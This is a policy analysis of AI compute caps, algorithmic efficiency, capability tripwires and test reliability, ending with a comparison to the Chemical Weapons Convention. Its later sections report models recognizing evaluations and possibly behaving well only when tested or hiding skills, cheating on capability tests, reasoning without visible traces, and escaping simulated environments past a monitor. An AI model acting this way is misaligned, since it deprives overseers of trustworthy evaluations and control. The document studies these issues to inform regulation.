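Suppose a law bans training above a cap of C, and algorithms improve by a factor g each year, so that developers need g times less computation to reach the same capability. After t years, a run at the cap produces a model that would have taken

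C × g^t

If algorithms become g times more efficient each year, a training run of C FLOP after t years can match a run of C × g^t FLOP with the algorithms of the first year. This adjusted figure is called effective compute. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, developers can match what once took 10^26 FLOP when g^t reaches 100. That takes about 4.2 years if g is 3 and 2.6 years if g is 6.

To keep capability constant, the cap would have to fall to C ÷ g^t after t years, a cut of two-thirds every year at g = 3 and five-sixths at g = 6.

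| Years since the start | A run of 10^24 FLOP matches (g = 3) | A run of 10^24 FLOP matches (g = 6) | Cap that holds capability still (g = 3) | Cap that holds capability still (g = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 7.7 × 10^20 |

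If officials lowered the cap once a year, it would be three or six times too high just before each revision. Revising it every two months would reduce the error to about 20% or 35%. Scholefield and colleagues found support for both schedules. Miotti and Wasil want a review at least once a year, while the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest one as often as every couple of months.

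Scher and colleagues point out that as the cap falls, the smallest chip clusters that governments must monitor would also shrink at the same rate. Their limit of 16 unmonitored H100s would drop to a single H100 in two and a half years at g = 3, or a year and a half at g = 6. Eventually ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues aren't sure governments could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

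### How fast algorithms improve

Scher and colleagues take g = 3 from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Anson Ho and others. The paper came out in March 2024, before the first reasoning models, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

A later estimate doubles the figure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that

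capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models. Members of a family share the same algorithms and data, so differences between them should come from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives

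g = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate of g is very uncertain, with a full range of 1 to 50. Two of the Llama families give values of 4 and 5, but the third gives 20. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the third family's result but found no strong reason to exclude it. When they looked at the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, they estimated g at about 9, with a range of 3 to 40. At that rate, after 2.1 years a cap of 10^24 would allow what once took 10^26.

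Two of their simplifications matter for a cap. They assumed that algorithms improve equally fast at every scale because they lacked the data to test this. If large runs benefit more than small ones, a low cap will loosen more slowly than the formula predicts. They also excluded distilled models, which learn from the output of other models, because their training compute understates what went into them. Developers under a cap would have a strong reason to use distillation, which could make the cap loosen faster.

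Ho and colleagues also estimate that if nobody used more training compute, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year, compared with the actual 0.55. On that central estimate, freezing the size of training runs would slow AI progress by a little under half. At that rate, developers could get from GPT-4's capability to GPT-5's in three and a half years.

Anthropic's disclosures of December 2026 suggest the savings have continued. Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and his colleague Sam McCandlish said that many took far less. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosures, Kaplan added that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 FLOP, even without limiting the speed of its own research.

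These statements don't give a value for g, because Anthropic has not published a figure for each model. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 after training it with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, allows a rough check. By November 2026 Anthropic had surpassed it with at least one model that took less than a fifth as much compute. A fivefold saving in 16 months means g was at least 3.3. This is only one comparison, between two companies, and Grok 4 may have been unusually inefficient.

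The largest models may still need more. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion thread about the disclosure, Vladimir Nesov noted that "most" allows for exceptions, and he thinks Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models may have taken more than 10^26 FLOPs. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, puts leading models at roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Both could be right if the companies differ in efficiency.

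### What this means for caps of 10^24, 10^25 and 10^27

Suppose governments adopted MIRI's cap of 10^24 in December 2026 but did nothing to slow research. Permitted runs would match a current run of 10^26 by early 2031 at g = 3, or by mid-2029 at g = 6. If one of the leading Claude models took only 3 × 10^25, developers could match it by early 2030 or late 2028 at the same growth rates. So approved developers could train the equivalent of models that already hack at an expert level about two to four years after the cap took effect.

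MIRI's cap has also loosened since the comparison with the models of August 2025. To be as strict as it was then, it would now have to start at about 2.3 × 10^23 at g = 3, or 9 × 10^22 at g = 6. Scher and colleagues expected such progress before an agreement took effect, and they say negotiators could change the numbers.

ControlAI's training licence and the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill both begin at 10^25 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year (g = 3), then by early 2029 a developer could match a current 10^26 FLOP run while staying below that threshold. If it falls sixfold each year (g = 6), a developer could do so by spring 2028. Lowering the threshold would cover more companies, and Sacks already objects that 10^25 could impose costs on smaller developers and help their richer competitors.

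Aguirre's cap of 10^27 wouldn't have stopped any of the models that Anthropic trained with less than 10^26. If Kaplan is right, a company could keep leading the field for years without coming near the cap. The cap would still prevent a sudden jump to a very large run, but Aguirre's safety tiers and liability rules would have to provide nearly all the protection.

The commenter backslashN called Anthropic's figure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because unmonitored chips may soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, for example, and methods have since become three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it, which would take about 200 years on 16 H100s.

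### More capability without a larger run

A developer at the cap can also use more computation to run a model. The company with 10,000 H100s could train a model of 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours. Running the model on all its chips for a year would then use about 3 × 10^26 operations, 300 times as many as training did. The chips could run 1,000 to 10,000 copies at human speed, by Aguirre's estimate of what a model like GPT-4 needs. Neither MIRI's draft nor Aguirre's limit on speed would prevent this.

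Post-training can make a model of fixed size much more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capability, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. Under MIRI's draft, post-training counts towards the total, so a developer would have to save some of its operations for that stage.

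Relying on post-training may also make models less safe. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and 机器之心 reports Kaplan's warning that a badly designed reward in even one of them can encourage misbehavior. Kaplan compared four models that had gone through the same post-training. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 on an automated measure of misbehavior, and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67 (lower is better). Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, but if the pattern holds, a cap that keeps models small could leave them worse behaved than larger ones. Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognizing tests, so it may have behaved well partly because it recognized that it was being tested.

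Distillation is another way to save computation. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn point out in *Beyond FLOPs* that New York's RAISE Act covers models distilled from those above its threshold, but California's SB 53 doesn't mention distillation. They also worry that a developer might stop training just below a threshold to avoid regulation, and release a model with more errors and biases than it would have had with further training.

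An old model can become more dangerous without further training. Someone might find a way to prompt it, or to connect several copies, that lets it carry out a cyberattack it could not manage before. The method could spread as a page of text. Scher and colleagues fear innovations that make much better use of inference or fine-tuning, partly because they might come with little warning. Lowering the training cap afterwards would not help, because the model already exists.

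### One dangerous model under four regimes

Suppose the company uses 500 of its H100s for a training run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP. On day ten, it publishes the parameters of a preview version. On day twelve, when the run reaches 5 × 10^23 FLOP, the model breaks into a well-defended test network without any hints, and everyone accepts the result. Anyone who downloaded the preview could probably give it the same skill with a little more training. Two competitors are halfway through similar runs.

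| | ControlAI | MIRI | Aguirre | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the run need permission? | No training licence, but the data center needed a compute licence | Yes, from the CTB and from American and Chinese inspectors | Only if the model is strong in all three properties | Only if the institutes set their threshold below 8 × 10^23 |
| Who can stop it? | The regulator's board | The CTB, unless the United States or China vetoes the order | The national authority if the run needed permission; otherwise a judge | The safety institutes, through the company's government |
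| Do the competitors stop? | If the board orders each to | Yes, if the CTB pauses the whole class of runs | Not automatically | Not until they fail their own audits |
| What happens to the parameters? | The board can order a shutdown; the general brief also allows deletion | The company keeps them while training is paused | The company keeps them but may need an approved safety case to release them | Development pauses |
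| What happens to the published preview? | The board can shut down models and applications within its reach | The pause does not cover it | The company may have to pay for harm | The pause does not recall it |
| Does the cap fall for everyone? | If the board lowers it | If the CTB lowers it and neither country vetoes | If the international agency lowers it | If the institutes lower it |

ControlAI's proposed regulator may be the last to hear about a run this small, but once it knows, it would have the broadest power to respond. ControlAI's British brief would let the regulator shut down applications as well as models, so it could stop a business from selling a service built on the preview, though it could not switch off a copy on a laptop abroad.

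Of the four, only MIRI's draft has an explicit power to stop the competitors with a single order. The CTB would still have to decide which runs belong to the same class. If it chose runs that use the same training method, a competitor with a slightly different method might continue. If it chose all runs above 10^23 FLOP, it would also stop medical models that had shown no sign of danger.

The pause in MIRI's draft applies to training, but the company already has a model that can break into networks. Article IV, which authorizes the pause, doesn't require the company to delete the model or stop running it. The CTB could ask for a copy to study. To keep the company from using the model, governments would need the controls on inference that Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid by stopping training early. A cap as strict as theirs was in August 2025 would have made the run illegal from the start.

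Under Aguirre's plan, the result depends on what else the model can do. If it is a general agent that can also hack at an expert level, it belongs in the tier that requires an approved safety and security plan before training, which the company does not have. If it can only hack, the company may not have needed permission to train it, and someone would have to ask a judge to intervene. The plan does more than the others for people harmed by the preview because they could sue the company, though suing would not get the files back.

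The conditional treaty does not specify its threshold, so it might not apply to the model at all. A threshold of 10^23, which one earlier proposal used, would cover the model, but one of 10^25 would not.

The company published the preview on day ten, and nobody can undo that. A rule against publishing any version of a model, including previews, before the finished model has passed its tests would have delayed the preview by a week or two. The rule would have limited the harm more than any order given on day twelve.

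### When a licence meets a tripwire

The company might argue that it had permission, kept to the conditions and should be allowed to finish the run. In all four regimes, a finding of danger is meant to override the permission, but the texts establish this in different ways and leave gaps.

ControlAI's prohibitions apply to every model, including licensed ones, and the board can order any of them to be shut down. But the British brief doesn't cover how long a shutdown lasts, what the company must show to restart, or whether a developer that followed its licence in good faith has broken the law.

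Under MIRI's draft, a pause overrides the inspectors' approval unless the United States or China vetoes it. If the model were a superintelligence, Article I would also apply, since it forbids countries from developing or deploying one "by any means". It is less clear whether Article I covers a model that can only hack. The article also forbids activities that "materially advance toward ASI as described in this Agreement", but the company could reply that the agreement describes those activities mainly through its limits on training and research, and that its run was within them.

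Aguirre assigns tiers by a model's abilities, so permission for a lower tier doesn't authorize a model that turns out to belong in a higher one. At 5 × 10^23 FLOP, the model is easily small enough to qualify for his safe harbor, but he doesn't make clear whether the developer loses that protection when a test shows that a small model is dangerous.

The conditional treaty lets the institutes pause development, whatever permission the company had before. The result on day twelve is clear enough to justify a pause under either version of the treaty's standard of proof.

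A short clause in each licence could fill many of these gaps. The licence would lapse as soon as the model crossed a named tripwire. The company would then have to stop training and running the model, secure every copy it held and tell the authority who had the others. The authority would immediately warn developers with similar runs and could order them to test before continuing. If the clause also protected companies from punishment when they promptly reported crossing a tripwire, engineers would have less reason to avoid testing for it.

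### Restricting research

If a ban on research stopped all improvement in algorithms, g would be 1 and a fixed cap would never loosen. A ban that only slowed improvement would still delay the loosening. At g = 1.5, for example, it would take more than 11 years before a run under a cap of 10^24 could match what once took 10^26.

MIRI's halt might have to last for decades. To keep the total improvement from algorithmic progress below a factor of 100 for 30 years, the research restrictions would have to hold annual progress to about 17%. A single discovery as important as the transformer, with its 7.2-fold saving in compute, would equal 13 years of progress at that rate. The ban would also come too late for methods that companies had already discovered but not yet used, though MIRI's whitelist could keep those out of approved runs.

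Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest a milder approach. They would use a law or voluntary commitments to limit the total computing power that AI companies use to make AI more capable. Companies could use the rest for safety research and to serve customers. Kaplan supports this idea with his view that computing power is perhaps the most important resource for AI research. He says companies need it for experiments and synthetic data even when the final training run is small.

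Such a limit would slow research without banning any publication or lecture, but companies would try to relabel their work to avoid it. Westover and Sheffield therefore prefer to define capabilities research broadly, even if that includes some harmless work, so that the definition doesn't miss dangerous work. They treat activities that need little computation as negligible. Scher and colleagues would disagree, because they worry about discoveries that a few people could make with little equipment.

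### Lowering the cap

Officials could also lower the cap as algorithms improve, but they would need to know the rate of improvement. Suppose they lower it threefold each year when g is actually 6. The effective compute allowed under the cap would double every year, growing 16-fold in four years. If they instead lowered it sixfold each year when g is actually 3, the cap would be 16 times stricter than intended after four years and would block harmless models. An estimate of g that ranges from 1 to 50 is little help in choosing a schedule.

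Recent data may make it harder to choose between loss and capability tests as the basis for the cap. Radar Digital reports that METR found the pre-training loss of OpenAI's models has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Capability has not accelerated to the same extent, and researchers don't agree on why. An official who set the cap by loss would lower it much faster than one who used capability tests.

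Existing laws have some flexibility that a treaty could copy. The European Commission can bring a model below 10^25 FLOP under the stricter rules of the AI Act if its capabilities present systemic risks, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn explain. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definition of a frontier model by January 1, 2027. US Treasury rules on investment in Chinese AI set a threshold of 10^24 FLOP for systems trained mainly on biological sequences and 10^25 for others. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump has rescinded, set these thresholds at 10^23 and 10^26 respectively. A lower cap for dangerous subjects would catch some specialized models without restricting everyone else, but it would miss a general model that had also learned biology.

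A regulator could measure things besides compute. The campaign group PauseAI would also count a model's parameters and consider whether developers expect the model to exceed GPT-4. Scholefield and colleagues report several objections to such measures, including that the number of parameters is harder to monitor than compute and that nobody has an objective way to measure the quality of training data.

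### Banning capabilities at any size

A ban on a capability doesn't loosen as algorithms improve. A law against models that can break into defended networks without help applies whether training took 10^26 FLOP or 10^22, and it also applies when better prompting or longer inference gives an old model that ability. ControlAI's prohibitions are therefore the most direct answer to the weakness of compute caps.

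Capability tripwires take effect later than a cap because a developer usually discovers a forbidden capability only after building a model that has it. By then employees may be using the model, and a thief may have copied it.

机器之心 describes two measures that could reduce the delay. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, so they can test models before release. Amodei has also suggested a cooling-off period of some days between training a new frontier model and using it for AI research. That would give evaluators time to find a dangerous skill before the model is used to build its successor. But both measures concern leading companies, and better algorithms will let smaller companies train equally capable models.

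## Whether capability tests can trigger a halt reliably

A ban on a capability depends on testing, because it takes effect only when someone finds the capability. The invented company was lucky on day twelve because its engineers happened to test for hacking, the model performed at its full ability, and the result was clear enough for everyone to accept.

### What a tripwire test has to do

Testers need a definition of the capability they are testing for. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has reached CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a known weapon with catastrophic potential. It has reached CB-2 if it can replace the world-class specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of that kind.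 As in other company frameworks, reaching either threshold calls for stronger safeguards but doesn't by itself halt training.

The testers then have to draw the capability out of the model. A model that refuses to answer gets a low score whatever it knows, so Anthropic ran several of its biology tests on an earlier version without the usual safeguards, though even that version occasionally refused. A model can also score low because it has too little time or computing power. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, reports that human participants had two to ten times the model's resources on a task that involved designing RNA sequences. With a bigger budget, the model might have scored higher. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of testing methods, finds that benchmarks often fail to establish the upper limit of what a model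 can do. A failed test is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one, because the testers may have missed a skill the model has.

A tripwire also needs a threshold score, which the authority should set before anyone sees the results. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic had decided to treat any score above 0.80 as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On a set of virology questions with images, experts averaged 0.221 and the model scored 0.58. Anthropic concluded only that the model "may" have crossed CB-1, because it weighs these scores together with other evidence. A company can work that way, but a law that stops a training run needs a test result that is enough to decide whether to stop it.

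Test results must also arrive before the model can do harm, which means before release for misuse by customers and before employees start using the model if it might act against its developer. Anthropic held a 24-hour review before using Claude Mythos Preview more widely inside the company, but the most worrying behavior appeared only afterwards, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. MIRI's draft would allow a 14-hour training run on 10,000 chips, which would finish before a review of that length.

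The tests discussed so far measure what a model can do, while others measure what it tends to do when it has the opportunity. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models play a research assistant at an AI company, looked for attempts to sabotage safety research, and confirmed none. This is some evidence about how the models behave in such situations, but it doesn't show that they couldn't sabotage research if they tried. ControlAI's safety cases would need evidence about tendencies, which is harder to get. Testers can give a model every chance to show a skill, but they can't test every situation that might lead it to misbehave.

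### How much a negative result tells a regulator

Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 AI models, one in five of which is dangerous. It can use a test that catches 95% of the dangerous models or one that catches 40%. Both tests wrongly flag 10% of the safe models.

| | Test that catches 95% | Test that catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 190 | 80 |
| Dangerous models missed | 10 | 120 |
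| Safe models flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Safe models cleared | 720 | 720 |
| Chance that a cleared model is dangerous | 10 ÷ 730 = 1.4% | 120 ÷ 840 = 14% |
| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 190 ÷ 270 = 70% | 80 ÷ 160 = 50% |

In general, let *p* be the chance of danger before the test, *s* the share of dangerous models that the test catches, and *f* the false-alarm rate. After a negative result, the chance of danger is

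*p*(1 − *s*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

A negative result from the better test cuts the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 1.4%, while one from the weaker test cuts it only to 14%. In both cases, the regulator sees only that the model passed. To know which figure applies, the regulator would have to know what share of dangerous models the test misses, and nobody has a large collection of dangerous models to try it on. Researchers can deliberately hide a skill in a model and see whether a test finds it, but a skill that arose during ordinary training may be harder to find.

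In the example of the $1 trillion cyberattack, permission made sense only if the chance of an attack was below 1%. Even the better test would fail that standard, which requires catching more than 96% of dangerous models. To get the chance down to 1 in 10,000, a test could miss only about one dangerous model in 2,800.

A negative result from the same test also becomes less reassuring as models improve, because more of the models tested will be dangerous. If half were dangerous, a model that tested negative would still have a 5% chance of being dangerous with the better test and a 40% chance with the weaker one.

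### Evidence from biology

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. It asked experts to rate the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and another gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4.

In another, less reassuring exercise, teams that combined a biologist with people skilled in using language models had 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. The specialists' teams did slightly better, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists' plans. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. CB-2 is about replacing scarce expertise, though planning a defense is not the same as developing a weapon. Anthropic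 gave more weight to the model's lack of original ideas, its poor strategic judgment and its tendency to make mistakes that only an expert would catch.

The outside assessment also concludes that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2. Its objections are that the decision may rest on fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check. For the earlier Mythos 5, Anthropic called the decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

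Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce without the model what teams had produced with it, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. However, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model has not reached CB-2 but asks what number would have changed Anthropic's mind. He also doubts that these methods would reveal a sudden jump in capability in advance.

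Such judgments may lean towards "not crossed". The online essay *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that one missing step is enough to argue that a model falls short. To show that a model has crossed the line, testers would need evidence that it can help all the way to a working weapon, and the experiment to get that evidence would be unethical. In the table's terms, such a test gives few false alarms but may miss many dangerous models.

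The closest thing to a direct experiment is the randomized trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Luca Righetti, who recommended this kind of trial, is one of its senior authors. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that model the process of making a virus. One group had the internet, and the other also had leading AI models of mid-2025 without their safety filters. The three core tasks were completed by 5.2% of the group with AI and 6.6% of the group without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

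That is four people against five, too few to rule out a substantial effect. The results are consistent with AI making success anywhere from a quarter to 2.6 times as likely. A trial of this size would miss a doubling of the success rate more often than not. The group with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62).

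The trial is good evidence that high scores on biology questions don't translate directly into laboratory success, but trials like it are too slow to serve as a tripwire. The laboratory work ended in August 2025 and the paper came out in February 2026, after newer models had replaced those in the trial. The hypothetical company would finish its three-week run before such a trial was half over.

### Models that recognize a test

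Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, is another obstacle besides the difficulty of measuring capabilities. A model that recognizes a test could behave well only while the test lasts, or deliberately do badly to hide a skill.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for signs of this in a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. This doesn't mean that the model behaved differently in 96% of cases. A model that suspected a test just as often in ordinary work couldn't use that suspicion to behave well only during tests.

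Anthropic's own figures come closer to measuring an effect. An automated review of the model's internal states found that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. The forum writer cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little indication of how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for the effect of this awareness.

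If a test misses something, the developer may still catch it by monitoring the model in use. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. One such property is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did not need to write down its reasoning to solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models had managed only six-minute problems this way.

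AISI also told models to break out of simulated test environments while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. When Mythos 5.2 tried to escape the weakest environment, it succeeded without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with under 15% for earlier models. This version had its safeguards off but still refused to try in 64% of its test runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that took the most complicated steps. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

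Models can also cause false alarms by cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. A model that exploits a flaw in a test may seem to have a skill it lacks, which might lead a regulator to halt a run. The cheating would still be worth investigating as evidence of how the model tends to behave.

### Whether better tests would be enough

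Supporters of a ban conclude that tests this unreliable are not enough to show that AI is safe. Small risks also add up. If regulators clear 50 models that each have a 1.4% chance of being dangerous, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one is dangerous is about 50%.

Supporters of tripwires reply that developers and regulators can improve the tests, leave a margin for error and test repeatedly. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, wants outside evaluators to have deeper access to models, including their internal workings, so that they can detect awareness a model doesn't express. This access would help most where a model is hiding something, and less in biology, where the testers' main difficulty is working out how a model's knowledge relates to what people can do in a laboratory.

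A regulator can create a margin by setting the tripwire well before the point of danger. The essay on warning levels suggests triggers that companies can measure, such as how much time a model saves or how often people have to correct it. If an earlier trigger raised the share of dangerous models caught from 40% to 80%, and false alarms from 10% to 30%, a cleared model would have a 7% chance of being dangerous instead of 14%, but the regulator would stop three times as many safe models. The margin also has to be wider than any jump in capability between tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists possible sudden changes with scale as a limitation of its assessment of misaligned AI.

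Running several tests helps if they fail for different reasons. Five independent tests that each catch 40% of dangerous models would together catch 92%, and a model that passed all five would have about a 3% chance of being dangerous. They would also flag 41% of safe models. If the model recognizes all five as tests, running five adds almost nothing over running one. The Institute for Security and Technology therefore recommends relying less on testing before release and more on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use and requiring developers to renew their authorization. That approach can only work for harm that starts small and can be noticed and stopped before it grows.

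Tripwires are less suited to loss of control than to hacking or biological weapons, because the model may influence its own test results and nobody knows how wide a safety margin to leave.

A regulator can partly make up for a weak test by treating an unclear result as a positive one. Anthropic does something similar when it adds safeguards for capabilities it isn't sure a model has. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that capability levels proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and that this uncertainty leaves only a weak case for action across the industry. If a law put the burden of proof on developers, regulators could act without waiting for a stronger case, but they would also stop many harmless models.

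### Why a ban needs tests too

A strict compute cap reduces the need for capability tests but doesn't remove it. Without tests, ControlAI's regulator could not judge a safety case, and Aguirre's authorities could not assign a model to a tier. MIRI's inspectors can approve a training run by reviewing its code, data and size. But if the CTB exempts a large medical model from the ban, somebody has to test whether the finished model is as narrow as its developer promised.

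Officials also need tests to decide how fast to lower a cap. These tests don't have to be as accurate as those used to clear a single model, because if they underrate every model by the same amount, they still measure the trend correctly. But if newer models are better at recognizing tests and hide more of their skills, progress will look slower than it is, and officials will leave the cap too high. If newer models cheat on tests more often, progress will look faster than it is, and officials could lower the cap too far.

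## What the chemical weapons and nuclear treaties offer as models

Governments already restrict two dangerous technologies that support large civilian industries. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but lets companies make toxic chemicals for plastics, dyes and medicines. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, bars most countries from building nuclear weapons but lets them run reactors. Both combine a ban with supervised exceptions, as a layered AI ban would, and MIRI's draft borrows from both.

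### A ban that depends on purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its 193 members to develop, make, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons. Under Article II, a toxic chemical is a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and its type and quantity must fit the purpose. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, law enforcement, protection against chemical weapons, and military uses that don't rely on poisoning people.

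The owner's explanation therefore has to fit the type and amount of chemical they hold. Nitrogen mustard is a blister agent, but doctors have also used it as a cancer drug. A hospital can justify holding a few grams but not a tonne, because no hospital has enough patients to need that much.

The definition covers any chemical that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, including chemicals that nobody has thought to list. Chlorine is not on any of the convention's lists, and water companies use it worldwide, but it becomes a chemical weapon when somebody loads it into a bomb. The same test applies to precursors, the ingredients used to make toxic chemicals.

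### Three schedules and one chemical

Inspectors can't observe what a chemical is intended for, and they can't visit every factory that handles toxic chemicals. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore lists the chemicals that matter most in three schedules, each with its own rules.

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical chemicals | Weapons with little civilian use, such as sarin and mustard gas | Precursors and toxic chemicals with modest civilian use | Chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene |
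| Limit on the total | 1 tonne per country at any time, and 1 tonne acquired per year | None | None |
| A site must declare its work above | 100 grams a year for research or medicine; any amount for protection | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | 30 tonnes produced a year |
| Routine inspections begin | At every declared facility | At ten times the amount for declaration | At 200 tonnes produced a year |

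Thiodiglycol, a solvent for inks and textile dyes, is in Schedule 2 because it is also a precursor of mustard gas. Iraq bought it from Western suppliers in the 1980s to make the gas. An ink factory that uses 600 kilograms a year has nothing to declare, because the limit for this chemical is 1 tonne. If the factory's use grows to 6 tonnes, its government has to report the site to the OPCW every year. Above 10 tonnes, international inspectors may visit to check that the factory's records are right and that nobody there is making a Schedule 1 chemical. The factory may buy as much thiodiglycol as it can use, but it may not export any to a country outside the convention, except in dilute mixtures or consumer goods.

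If the owner then sets aside one drum to make mustard gas for an attack, that drum is already a chemical weapon, even though it has the same contents as the drum beside it and the amount is far below any limit in the schedules. The drum is illegal under the purpose test, and the schedules determine how likely an inspector is to find out.

The convention limits production capacity as well as amounts of chemicals. Article II generally treats equipment designed or used to make Schedule 1 chemicals as a weapons factory, which its owner must declare and eventually destroy or convert. It exempts plants with a capacity below 1 tonne a year, but not larger plants that produce less than that. MIRI's draft similarly limits both training runs and unmonitored chips.

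### How the Novichoks got onto the list

In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, tried to kill the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. The Novichoks were not in the schedules. The purpose test already made it illegal to use one as a weapon, but listing them would subject them to the strictest rules on declaration and inspection.

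Changing the main text of the convention takes a special conference at which no country votes against the change. Technical changes to the schedules are easier. If the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council recommends a change and no member country objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If a country objects, the annual conference of all members decides, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority.

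The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted their proposal on October 16, 2018, according to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). The Executive Council recommended it in January 2019. Russia objected at first but changed its position after other countries accepted its own proposal to list further chemicals, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. The conference approved both proposals on November 27, 2019. They added five families of chemicals to Schedule 1, the first additions since the convention came into force, Chemistry World reports. The new rules took effect on June 7, 2020, the date given in the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019).

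The process took almost 20 months from the first proposal and 27 from the attack. The delay did limited harm because the purpose test applied throughout and Novichoks did not become deadlier in the meantime. A compute cap, however, becomes looser during a delay as the computation needed for a given capability falls. If that amount falls threefold a year, a cap that takes 20 months to revise will be about six times too loose when the revision takes effect. If it falls sixfold a year, the cap will be about 20 times too loose.

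### Where the comparison with AI works and where it fails

Each main part of the convention has a rough counterpart in a layered AI ban.

| Chemical Weapons Convention | Counterpart in AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose test | A default ban with exemptions for uses such as medicine | A developer with a harmless purpose can still produce a dangerous model |
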